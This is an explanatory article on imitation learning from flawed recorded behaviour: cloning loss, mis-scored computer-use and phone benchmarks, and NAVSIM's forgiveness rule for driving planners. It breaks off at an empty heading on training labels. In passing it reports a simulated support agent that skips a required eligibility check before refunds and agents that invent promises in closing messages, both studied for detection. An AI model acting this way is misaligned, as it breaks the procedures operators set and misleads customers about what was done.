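# Learning from flawed demonstrations: how recorded behaviour that failed is scored and trained on

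## What a flawed record is and why copying it is a problem

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the aim as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that picks an action in each situation. The system learns its policy from trajectories, which are recorded sequences of the situations, actions and results in one attempt at a task, such as a drive across town, a hospital stay or a session in a web browser. A log is a stored collection of trajectories produced by people or machines.

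Developers also use logs to grade policies. Many benchmarks use match scoring, which treats the recorded action at each step (the reference action) as correct and scores a policy by how often or how closely its own action agrees. *PRO-CUA* (2026) describes a typical rule for agents that operate a computer, under which the agent earns credit if it chooses the same type of action as the reference and its click lands inside the box around the reference target.

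Both uses depend on the quality of the record, which is often poor. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review, notes that optimal, noise-free demonstrations are rare in practice, because human experts are inconsistent and finding the best solution can take too much computation. Most applications use whatever demonstrations are available.

### What behaviour cloning optimises

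The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded situation. Write sᵢ for the i-th recorded situation, aᵢ for the action that the operator took there, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. For a log of N steps, training minimises the loss

L(π) = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

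This loss is the average negative log-probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action. With natural logarithms, a step's loss is 0 if the policy gave that action probability 1, 0.69 at probability 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01, and infinite at zero. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy that minimises the average loss chooses actions with the same frequencies as the log. If operators chose an action on 70% of their visits to a situation, that policy also chooses it 70% of the time.

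The formula has no term for what happened after a click, so it gives a click that ruined the task the same weight as one that completed it.

### Five ways a record can be flawed

The obvious flaw in a record is a wrong action. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In one, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A trainer should keep the policy from imitating such a step, but deleting it may go too far, because a later recovery makes sense only if the mistake is still in the record.

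Sometimes the action was sound and the environment failed. Another agent in the same audit, looking for a place to eat, hit a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps automated visitors out. Its searches were reasonable, so penalising them because the run ended badly teaches the policy to avoid searching. The right response is to stop blaming the action for the outcome, and to repair or drop the task. Dong and colleagues found seven broken tasks of this sort among the 150 failures.

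A recorded action can also be one of several good ones. For example, two menus might lead to the same setting, and the operator happened to use the left one. A policy that copies this record will work, but match scoring marks the other menu as an error, so the scoring rule should accept any of the good actions. Training has trouble mainly when actions are continuous and the model outputs an average. If one driver steers left round a tree and another steers right, the average goes into the tree. When the demonstrators are imperfect, nobody knows in advance whether two different actions for the same situation are both good or one is a mistake. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* notes that such logs need some aggregation or filtering, or the policy gets worse.

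Some records misstate what happened. WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of real websites, scored a run as a failure after the agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations that the task asked for. Dong and colleagues found 16 such errors (10.7%) in the 150 recorded failures they audited. The rate varied a good deal between checkers, with five of 23 on WebArena and none of 24 on WorkArena, which tests agents on enterprise software. In these cases only the label needs correcting, and a trainer who discards every run marked "failed" loses correct demonstrations. Because the audit covered only recorded failures, it gives no estimate of how many recorded successes were false.

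Finally, an attempt may succeed by breaking the rules. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk whose written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund. The software pays the refund even if the agent skips the check, as a real payments system would. An agent that skips the check on a full-price refund can leave the customer with the same money and the same closing message as an agent that follows the procedure. Keeping only successful runs would keep this one too, so catching the violation requires looking at the steps.

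A record can therefore be marked "failed" because of a wrong click, a dead server or a faulty checker, and a refund can be marked "succeeded" with or without the check.

### What a trainer can do about a flawed record

Filtering removes flawed records before training or scoring. Weighting keeps them but gives each step a weight wᵢ, so that some count more than others and the loss becomes −(1/N) × Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). According to *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), the weights can come from confidence scores, learned estimates of a demonstrator's reliability, or models that estimate the value of an action. Work on hospital records and on robots uses other methods to set them.

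Loss masking applies to models that take a whole transcript as input. The flawed step stays in the input but has zero weight in the loss, so the model is not trained to produce it. Conditioning means training on good and bad records together, each labelled by quality, and then supplying the label for good behaviour when the model is used. The policy becomes π(a | s, z), where z is the label.

Relabelling changes the stated goal of a failed trajectory to one that it did achieve. An operator who was asked to book a table for Tuesday but booked Wednesday has correctly demonstrated how to book Wednesday. Robotics researchers also use the word for a riskier operation, in which a model replaces the recorded action with one that it predicts to be better. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) reports a method that relabels robot runs in this way and discards replacement actions that fail a consistency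 test. The robot policy succeeded 96.3% of the time on one task and 98.9% on another with the test, but only 31.4% and 9.5% without it. On all four tasks in the comparison, unfiltered relabelling did worse than a simpler method that learned only from the retained human actions and masked the rest.

### A worked example: submit or refresh

Suppose a log records 100 visits to the same web form. On 70 visits, the operator pressed "submit" straight away and the request timed out. On the other 30, the operator refreshed the page first and the form went through. Assume for now that the refresh made the difference, perhaps because the page held an expired session.

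| Policy | Expected match with the log | Success rate | Cloning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always submits | 70% | 0% | infinite |
| Perfect clone (submits 70% of the time) | 58% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Always refreshes | 30% | 100% | infinite |

Match scoring ranks these policies in exactly the reverse order of their success. This holds beyond the four rows, because a policy that submits with probability p has an expected match of 0.3 + 0.4p and a success rate of 1 − p, so raising p always increases the match and lowers the success rate. The cloning loss is no better a guide. It is lowest for the perfect clone, which has the operator's 30% success rate, and higher for the coin-tosser, which succeeds more often.

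With outcome labels, the trainer can make the clone refresh more often. If the trainer filters out the 70 timeouts, the clone always refreshes. Conditioning it on "it worked" has the same effect. If the trainer instead gives successful visits five times the weight, the clone's rate of refreshing rises to 150 out of 220, or 68%.

Now suppose that the timeouts happened because the server was down during the 70 visits. It was back up during the 30, and refreshing had no effect. Pressing "submit" was the right action, and a policy that always does so will succeed whenever the server is up, so match scoring now rewards the right behaviour. Filtering discards 70 good demonstrations and teaches the policy to refresh needlessly. That does little harm on a web form, but the same inference about a drug or a braking manoeuvre could do a lot of harm.

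The 100 rows are identical in the two stories. The log could distinguish the two stories only if someone had pressed "submit" directly while the server was up, and nobody did. Filtering or weighting the rows can't supply that observation, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as the server's status history or a few new trials.

In a third case, the same action sometimes works and sometimes fails by chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses the effect of conditioning in this case, using a small gambling problem with three actions that appear equally often in the log. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and otherwise loses so much that its average is −2.5. The third never pays 1. Among the trajectories that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble, because the lost gambles have been filtered out. A policy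 that imitates these trajectories earns (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17 on average, whereas always taking the safe action would earn 1. More data does not help, because the proportions are already correct.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy conditioned on an outcome can reliably achieve it only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the odds of what the environment does next. Knowing that a run earned 1 violates this condition, because it implies that the gamble succeeded. They propose sorting trajectories into groups whose labels carry no information about luck, then conditioning on each group's average return. This method scored 1.0 on the gambling problem, against −0.02 for plain conditioning. On the puzzle game 2048, where the best possible score was again 1, it scored 0.81 against 0.57. Relabelling a failed run with the goal it happened to reach has the same weakness as plain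 conditioning, because it also treats the run as a good example of how to reach that goal.

### When a copy can beat its demonstrators

The perfect clone in the table did only as well as the operator, as one would normally expect. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* stresses that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. But it can, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out one set of conditions for this in *Transcendence*.

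If several demonstrators each supply an equal share of the log in every situation, the clone that minimises the loss reproduces the average of their behaviour. Its expected reward is the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator. To do better than the best demonstrator, the clone must stop sampling actions in proportion to how often the demonstrators chose them. In language models, a setting called temperature controls this. At 1 the model samples from its learned probabilities, and close to zero it nearly always takes the most probable option. Zhang and colleagues showed that low temperature amounts to a vote among the demonstrators. If each one errs in a different way, the errors are spread over many actions while the correct choices fall on the same one, so the vote is right more often than any single demonstrator.

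They tested this on chess by training models on public Lichess games to predict the next move from the moves so far. The models saw no ratings and no picture of the board, and the players in their training data were rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The gain came mostly from relatively few positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

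The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 is systematic rather than random. The moves in the higher-rated data were also less varied, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure variety, but this evidence is only suggestive.

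On the web form, the operator's most common action is the wrong one, so lowering the temperature makes the clone favour that action and cuts its success rate from 30% to zero.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, later studied both conditions under tighter control. They invented a fictional world and had simulated experts write about it, each with some true and some false beliefs. When every expert knew only 20% of the facts and the false beliefs were random, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. With ordinary sampling it stayed close to 20%. However, they designed the experts' errors to be independent, and they point out that real non-experts tend to share misconceptions.

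A model can still outperform the people it learns from in that case if those who understand a topic write more about it than those who don't. In the simulation, with enough experts and a strong enough tendency of this kind, accuracy was close to perfect even when each expert knew only a tenth or a hundredth of the facts. This suggests that if the best operators handled most of the hard situations in a log of behaviour, plain cloning will do less harm than the average skill in the log would imply.

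Errors in machine-produced logs seem unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and more so when both models are accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Both papers tested question answering, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for clicks and commands. But the mechanism carries over well enough that pooling runs from several similar agents adds records without adding much independence.

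### How well people and models can spot a flawed step

If voting will not remove the errors, someone or something has to find them, and the outcome of a run is a poor guide to which steps were wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports expert labels for all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents, across four sets of tasks. Between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct, depending on the task set, and between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. Discarding failed runs therefore removes many correct steps and keeps some wrong ones.

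The experts labelled each step correct, incorrect, or neutral. Neutral steps are reasonable but achieve little, and include those that fail for unavoidable external reasons, such as a "page not found" error from a valid address. Repeating a failed action without changing strategy is incorrect. Later steps that depend on an earlier mistake are also incorrect, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Under these rules, pressing "submit" and getting a server timeout is a neutral step, but pressing it again in the same way is incorrect. The recorded action is the same both times, so a labeller has to read the history.

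Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.767. The experts could see suggestions from three language models while labelling, which might have made their labels more similar. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps, so the suggestions probably had only a modest effect.

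Models did less well. The best of the 20 that Fan and colleagues tested, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and located the first error in 65.8% of runs. Stronger models have appeared since. The models had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they struggled to separate from errors and often labelled as correct. These steps are hard to judge partly because whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent does with the result five steps later.

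Errors seem even harder to detect in graphical interfaces. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 5,634 computer-use steps, of which about 500 were errors, and deliberately kept runs whose outcome was hard to determine from the screenshots. Its best automatic judge found 43% of the errors, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were errors. Filtering with that judge would remove roughly 215 bad steps and 226 good ones. This would usefully reduce the share of errors in the log from about 9% to 5.5%, but about 285 errors would remain.

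It is even harder to say which step caused a failure. For *CUADebug* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had two annotators trace 204 failed computer-use runs back to the earliest mistake that caused the failure, and the annotators picked the same step in 85.8% of cases. On the largest group of runs, models matched the human answer between 21% and 29% of the time. An inexact diagnosis can still be useful. Agents that restarted from the point a model had identified, using its advice, recovered 28.5% of the failed tasks, compared with 13.9% with no diagnosis and 31.9% with a human diagnosis. The prompts differed between these conditions, so the comparison is rough.

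How well a model judges a run depends on what it can see. Mohammadi gave a small language model only the customer's request and the agent's closing message. The model could not detect faults that leave the message unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often. When the same model saw the full run and was told to check each step, it caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. It was still bad at noticing promises that the agent had invented in the message. Dong and colleagues' two model judges also did worse with less evidence, finding 14 and 10 wrongly failed runs with screenshots but only 8 and 6 without them.

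Some flaws may be detectable without a judge. The most common genuine failure in that audit, at 29.5%, was an agent repeating an action that had no effect, and a short program could scan a log for repeated actions on an unchanged screen. Dong and colleagues propose such a scan but have not measured its accuracy. They warn that it could flag an agent that was only waiting for the server, because the screen also stays unchanged while a page loads.

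## Phone and desktop benchmarks that grade agents against recorded clicks

Many benchmarks for agents that operate phones or computers use match scoring on a log of people doing the same tasks. These benchmarks avoid live testing, which is the most direct method but is slow, expensive, and hard to repeat because apps and websites change.

### How step-by-step grading works

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure, which they call offline evaluation, in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. At each step, the agent receives the instruction, the recorded history so far and the current screenshot, and proposes an action. A program compares this action with the reference action, then moves on to the next recorded screenshot whatever the agent proposed.

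In offline evaluation, the agent never sees the result of its own choice. If it opens a search box where the person opened a menu, it fails the step. It then has to continue from the open menu, with a history in which it appears to have opened that menu itself. Offline evaluation relies on the assumptions that the agent stays on the recorded path and that the person's history is a fair substitute for its own.

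Benchmarks usually report the share of steps that match, and sometimes also the share of tasks in which every step matches. Small scoring errors greatly lower the whole-task figure. If the matching rule wrongly rejects 5% of good actions, independently at each step, a flawless agent gets full marks on only 74% of six-step tasks.

### Android in the Wild and its human judges

In *Android in the Wild*, Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) released 715,142 recorded phone sessions, far more than any earlier collection, along with rules for deciding whether an agent's action matched the recorded one. Both actions had to be of the same type. Two taps matched if they landed within 14% of the screen's size of each other, or if both landed inside the same on-screen element after the program enlarged its box to 240% of its original size. Two scrolls matched if both were vertical or both were horizontal,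 so scrolling up matched scrolling down.

These rules allow a wide margin for where an agent taps, but they don't allow a different route to the same result. A tap on a neighbouring button could pass, but an agent failed the step if it pressed the phone's back button where the person had used the app's back arrow, even though the two usually do the same thing.

Rawles and colleagues compared the scores with human judgement for one agent, using about 87 sessions in each of four test conditions. A judge passed a session only if every action was correct and the agent reached the goal. The judges usually passed more sessions than full matching did, mainly because full matching rejects valid alternatives. Rawles and colleagues conclude that the full-match score is a lower bound on true success, which fits their data, but the rules don't guarantee it because a 14% tolerance can also let a wrong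 tap through. The share of matching steps tended to rise and fall with the human score, but results for a single agent are weak evidence of whether the measure would rank different agents correctly.

### How AndroidControl-Curated revised the record

AndroidControl, a later benchmark of the same type, has 15,283 demonstrations. The best agents' scores seemed to plateau at around 60% on its harder tasks. In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) blamed much of the shortfall on the benchmark. They had begun to suspect it when training on more of its data sometimes made their models less accurate.

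They started with the rule for clicks. In their account, the original rule accepts a proposed point p only if it lies within a distance τ of the recorded point g, and τ is often zero:

‖p − g‖ ≤ τ

They replaced this with p ∈ B(g), where B(g) is the box around the smallest interface element that contains the recorded point, so a tap anywhere on the right button now counts. The boxes come from the screen description that Android supplies to accessibility tools. Rawles and colleagues warn that these descriptions are often poor or missing. If a button is absent from the description, the smallest listed element could be a whole panel, and the rule would accept a tap anywhere on it.

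Leung and colleagues next looked for faulty tasks. They ran three strong agents (Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1) and selected for review every task that all three failed, reasoning that such a task was more likely to be flawed than too hard for all of them. A language model received each task with the agents' failed attempts and returned a diagnosis, a proposed correction to the instruction or the reference action, and a justification. Human experts then checked a large random sample of the corrections.

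Some instructions were unclear. One was to find literature artwork by a particular DeviantArt user, with no indication of where in the app to look. Other steps had several valid actions. In a search for a venison goulash recipe, the reference action was to type the text, so an agent that tapped the search bar first was marked wrong. The most common fault was a wrong reference action. In the art app Artsy, with literature results already on the screen, the reference action was a left swipe that did not advance the task.

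Leung and colleagues state that about 30% of the benchmark was flawed. They also report unclear instructions in 24.13% "of samples", several valid actions in 8.12% and wrong reference actions in 37.63%. These add up to about 70%, so they can't all be shares of the whole benchmark. Most likely they are shares of the tasks that went to review, and those tasks made up about 30% of the benchmark. On that reading, wrong reference actions affected about 11% of the benchmark and the three faults together about 21%. The process diagram in *AndroidControl-Curated* fits this, since it labels one group of tasks as about 30% of the total and another as about 20%.

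Scores on the hard subset rose at both stages:

| Agent | Original (%) | With boxes (%) | With boxes and corrected tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2 | 71.7 | 76.5 |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 75.3 |

Between 61% and 74% of each agent's gain came from the boxes. The corrected tasks added 3.1 to 6.2 points.

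The box rule concerns where a click lands, so it shouldn't affect how often an agent picks the right type of action. That rate moved by 2.1 points or less for four of the agents, but for Qwen3-VL-235B it rose from 67.3% to 82.9%. Something else probably changed between the two runs, such as the prompt or the way the program parsed the model's answers, and that change may account for part of that agent's gain.

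Leung and colleagues define success as getting every step of a task right, but their reported success rates look more like step scores. On the final version, Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right type of action 88.2% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly, it would choose the right type at every step in only about half of tasks of average length (5.5 steps), so its reported success rate of 76.5% is implausible as a whole-task score. This matters because Leung and colleagues take the scores as a sign that such agents are close to practical use.

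### Why the corrections could hardly lower a score

Every task in the review pool already counted as a failure for the three agents used to select it, so corrections could only raise their scores. Any other agent could lose credit only if it had matched a faulty reference action that all three had missed. The scores would therefore have risen even if the benchmark's errors had favoured the agents as often as they had hurt them.

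Scoring errors favour an agent when it reproduces a wrong reference action and gets credit for the step. If this lets any one of the three agents pass the task, the task never goes to review. InfiGUI-R1 seems especially likely to pass tasks this way, because its developers trained it on more than 31,000 samples from the original AndroidControl, where it could have learned the recorders' habits.

Suppose that 12 of 100 steps have a wrong reference action. An agent acts correctly on 70 of the other 88 steps. On the 12 with wrong references, it acts correctly 8 times and copies the recorded mistake 4 times. The original benchmark gives it 70 + 4 = 74 points, four fewer than the 78 steps on which it acted correctly. If reviewers examine only the mismatches, they give credit for the 8 correct actions but leave the points for the 4 copied mistakes, so the score rises to 82, which is four points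 too high.

These numbers are invented. The real size of the effect depends on how often agents copy recorded mistakes. Checking a random sample of the steps that agents got "right" would measure how often that happens, which a review of failures cannot do.

The review may have raised scores in other ways. The language model proposed new reference actions after seeing what the agents had tried, which could have biased it toward accepting their choices. Some rewritten instructions are also easier to follow. The new DeviantArt instruction, for example, names the section of the app to explore, which the agent previously had to work out. More specific instructions make the matching test fairer, but real users often give vague ones that an agent has to handle.

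Leung and colleagues also trained one of the agents in the table, Magma-R1. It gained 17.7 points in total, more than any other agent, and moved from third place to second. They say its 2,400 training samples were selected from AndroidControl-Curated, but in their pseudocode the training data comes from the original AndroidControl, so it is unclear how well they separated training tasks from test tasks. Magma-R1's result is therefore weaker evidence than the gains of agents other teams built.

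The original benchmark was still clearly too harsh in places. The Artsy swipe is wrong under any interpretation, and an agent should not fail for tapping a different part of the right button. But the revised scores are better treated as an optimistic estimate than as the agents' "true potential".

### Accepting several actions at each step

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, built AgentNetBench from 100 recorded Windows and macOS tasks. They reviewed every task by hand and removed redundant actions. To allow for valid alternatives, they listed several acceptable actions for each step. (They deliberately left mistakes in the project's training data, as a later section explains.) Clicks and scrolls must land in a box around the target, and scrolls must also go in the right direction. Keyboard shortcuts must match exactly, while typed text is scored by how many characters differ.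 The agent must also declare the task finished at the right step.

People checked every task, not only those that agents failed, so they could also catch errors that would have favoured an agent. The process still depends on annotators thinking of every reasonable action. It also treats all the listed actions as equally good, whereas a driving benchmark covered later has people rate the alternatives.

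Wang and colleagues compared AgentNetBench scores with success on OSWorld-Verified, where agents carry out tasks on a running Ubuntu computer. They report a clear positive relation that follows a power law when agents may take at most 15 steps. Their results for five models were:

| Model | AgentNetBench steps matched (%) | Live tasks completed, 15 steps (%) | Live tasks completed, 100 steps (%) |
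|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2 | 24.3 | 26.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1 | 29.7 | 34.8 |

The match score separates the weak models from the strong ones, but it is a poor measure of how much they differ on live tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched two-thirds of the steps but completed fewer than 5% of live tasks. OpenAI CUA's match score was only 6.1 points higher, yet it completed about six times as many live tasks.

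Accumulating errors explain only part of this. An agent that is right on 67% of steps would get eight in a row right 4% of the time, close to the live result for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The same calculation gives 8% for OpenAI CUA, but its live result is 26%. Live success also depends on noticing mistakes and recovering from them, which step-by-step grading never tests because it puts the agent back on the recorded path.

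Success on live tasks also depends on stopping at the right step. OpenAI CUA did this in 80.0% of the recorded tasks, compared with 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B. Stopping makes up less than a tenth of the actions in AgentNetBench, so this difference barely affects the average. That may help explain why OpenCUA-7B beat OpenAI CUA on the benchmark but did worse live. The live gap was 1.7 points at 15 steps, which is within the variation between runs, but 4.8 points at 100 steps. Wang and colleagues also note that their own models have an advantage on AgentNetBench because its tasks resemble their training data and use the same set of actions.

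A match score can reveal little about whether an agent stops at the right step, as a more recent result shows. Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *T2T Technical Report*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 350,000 samples they had extracted automatically from software tutorial videos. The model's AgentNetBench score rose only from 63.56% to 65.23%. Before training, it never ended a task at the right step. Afterwards it did so 21.65% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary clicks fell slightly. They did not test whether the trained model completes more live tasks.

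On AndroidControl, with box matching and an explicit instruction for each step, training on the tutorial data raised the score from 72.57% to 80.36%. Training the original model on only about 6,000 samples from AndroidControl's training log raised it more, to 84.08%, even though click accuracy fell from 89.52% to 83.71%. Part of that gain may come from learning how the people who recorded the log used their phones, which helps less with other people's tasks.

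### Bringing the test closer to live use

Qu and colleagues tried to make offline scores more realistic without running a device. In their "semi-online" version, when the agent's action matches the reference, its own action and reasoning go into the history it sees at later steps. When the action doesn't match, the test uses the recorded history as before, and the agent still can't leave the recorded path. Across six models, this score tracked live success on AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs real Android apps, more closely than the ordinary match score did. Six models are too few to establish how well it predicts live success, and Qu and colleagues don't offer it as a substitute for live tests.

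Their results also show how match scores could mislead a developer. Several models scored higher with step-by-step reasoning turned off. For example, MiMo-VL-7B-SFT matched 70.31% of steps on the GUI-Odyssey benchmark without reasoning and 56.56% with it. But when Qu and colleagues let models make eight attempts at each step and counted the step as correct if any attempt matched, scores were higher with reasoning. They conclude that reasoning leads a model to consider more of the workable options and to choose any one of them less consistently. This is plausible, but a model that had become erratic could show the same pattern, because a benchmark with one reference action can't separate a good alternative from a mistake.

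### Using a log to describe agents instead of grading them

A log can be useful even if nobody knows which of its actions were right. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, use one to find out which agents behave alike. They give every agent the same recorded histories and compute the log-probability that it assigns to each recorded action. They then subtract the agent's own average, and the remaining numbers give its position on a "map". With M steps, the coordinate for step k is

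zₖ = (ℓₖ − ℓ̄) / √M

where ℓₖ is the log-probability of the recorded action at step k and ℓ̄ is the agent's average over all steps. The distance between two agents is the ordinary straight-line distance between their positions.

Suppose three agents assign these log-probabilities to the same three recorded actions:

- Agent A: −1, −3, −2
- Agent B: −2, −4, −3
- Agent C: −3, −1, −2

After subtracting the averages, A and B both have the values 1, −1, 0, so they occupy the same point, although B assigned every action a lower probability. A and C have the same average, but C has the values −1, 1, 0 and lies 1.63 away from A. If the second recorded action was a blunder, the values for that step still show that C is more likely than A to make it.

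The average log-probability, which the method discards, is the cloning loss from the previous section with its sign reversed. It is the part that most resembles a match score, and it was a poor guide to success. Fujikawa and colleagues placed 100 language models on a map using 500 trajectories from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They predicted each model's success rate on new ALFWorld tasks from the known success rates of its neighbours on the map. These predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size and 0.20 for those from the average log-probability.

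Models close together on the map also acted alike when Fujikawa and colleagues ran them. In ALFWorld, their sequences of actions were more similar than those of models with nearly the same success rate. The map worked less well on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks and the closest of the four test environments to the benchmarks above. Predictions from neighbouring models had a correlation of only 0.28 there, against 0.64 for model size.

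The method needs the probability that a model gives to a specified action. Many commercial services don't provide this, so the study covers only models with downloadable weights. The distances are reliable mainly for ranking pairs of agents by similarity. In a check on eight models, they put the pairs in nearly the right order, but the implied differences in behaviour were typically 7.5 times too large. The recorded actions need not be good, but the log has to include situations in which the agents would act differently.

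## NAVSIM: grading a driving planner when the recorded driver broke the rule

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path. The easiest way to grade one is to measure how far its path lies from the one a human driver took in the same recorded scene. This penalises valid alternatives, as grading a phone agent against recorded taps does. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that instead checks the planned path against rules, such as staying on the road and not hitting anything. But human drivers also break these rules, or appear to, so the benchmark needed a way to score planners in those scenes.

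### How NAVSIM scores a plan

Each scene comes from a log of real city driving. The planner receives the sensor data from one moment, the car's recent motion, and a command to go left, straight or right. It returns a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then drives a virtual car along this path on an overhead map, and the planner cannot change the path on the way. In version 1, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2, in which other vehicles respond to the virtual car.

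Version 2 combines nine checks into the extended predictive driver model score (EPDMS):

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

| Term | What earns full marks | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault | 0, ½ or 1 |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| DDC | Not driving against the traffic | 0, ½ or 1 |
| TLC | Not entering a junction on red | 0 or 1 |
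| TTC | Never coming within a set time of a collision | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress along the route, relative to a reference planner | 0 to 1 |
| LK | Not spending more than 2 seconds over 0.5 m from the lane centre | 0 or 1 |
| HC | Continuing the car's recent motion smoothly | 0 or 1 |
| EC | Agreement between one plan and the next | 0 or 1 |

A zero on any of the four multiplied terms makes the whole score zero. The other five form a weighted average, so a plan that fails lane keeping and gets full marks on everything else scores 14/16, or 87.5 on the 100-point scale that most papers use.

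Version 1 used a shorter formula, the PDMS, with a single comfort term C:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

It had no term for traffic lights or lane keeping.

### From dropping scenes to forgiving faults

In version 1, Dauner and colleagues dropped every scene in which the human driver's own path scored below 0.8. They did this to ensure that each remaining scene had an acceptable solution and to remove scenes with bad annotations, such as a misplaced box around a parked car. They also dropped scenes that were too easy, in which a car that held its speed and heading scored above 0.8. The human drivers' average score rose from 91 to 95, and the average for holding speed and heading fell from 79 to 22.

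This filter could catch only the faults that the version 1 score measured. A driver who straddled two lanes for three seconds could still score above 0.8, so the scene was kept. When version 2 added a check for lane keeping, the recorded driver failed it in thousands of the retained scenes.

Cao and colleagues dealt with this by adding forgiveness. For each check m, the score uses the following value in place of the planner's own result:

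- 1, if the human scored 0 on check m in that scene
- the planner's own result on check m, otherwise

The supplementary material gives two kinds of reason why a recorded driver may be marked as breaking a rule. The first is annotation error. In one scene a truck hid a traffic signal, and the dataset records the light as red although the surrounding video shows it was green. The human therefore appears to run a red light, as would any planner that correctly drove on. The second is a justified manoeuvre. On a narrow turn, a driver passed close to a stationary car, which was safe and normal but broke the time-to-collision rule. A driver might also cross briefly into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

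Cao and colleagues also warn that forgiveness could hide important failures, "since human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". The rule is broad because it forgives the planner for failing any check on which the human scored zero, without comparing what the two did. If the human drifted 60 cm from the lane centre for three seconds, a planner that swerves by several metres passes the lane-keeping check, although it may still fail others.

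### A worked example: the lane-keeper and the drifter

In an example scene, the human driver spends three seconds well away from the lane centre. One planner, the lane-keeper, stays in the middle of its lane and gets 0.8 for progress. Another, the drifter, leaves the lane centre for three seconds but gets 0.9 for progress. The lane-keeper gets full marks on everything else, and so does the drifter, except for a zero for lane keeping.

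| | Lane-keeper | Drifter |
|---|---|---|
| Without forgiveness | (5 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.94 | (5 + 4.5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.84 |
| With forgiveness | (5 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.94 | (5 + 4.5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.97 |

Forgiving the violation puts the drifting planner ahead, and the scores are the same whatever caused the human driver to drift. This is fair if the map put the lane centre in the wrong place, because the planner did nothing wrong and made better progress. But if the human was looking at a phone, the planner has repeated a real fault and wins because of it.

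Forgiveness changes the score more for the multiplied checks. A planner that runs a red light would otherwise score zero, but with forgiveness it can get a perfect score if the human driver ran the light too.

### How forgiveness entered the training labels

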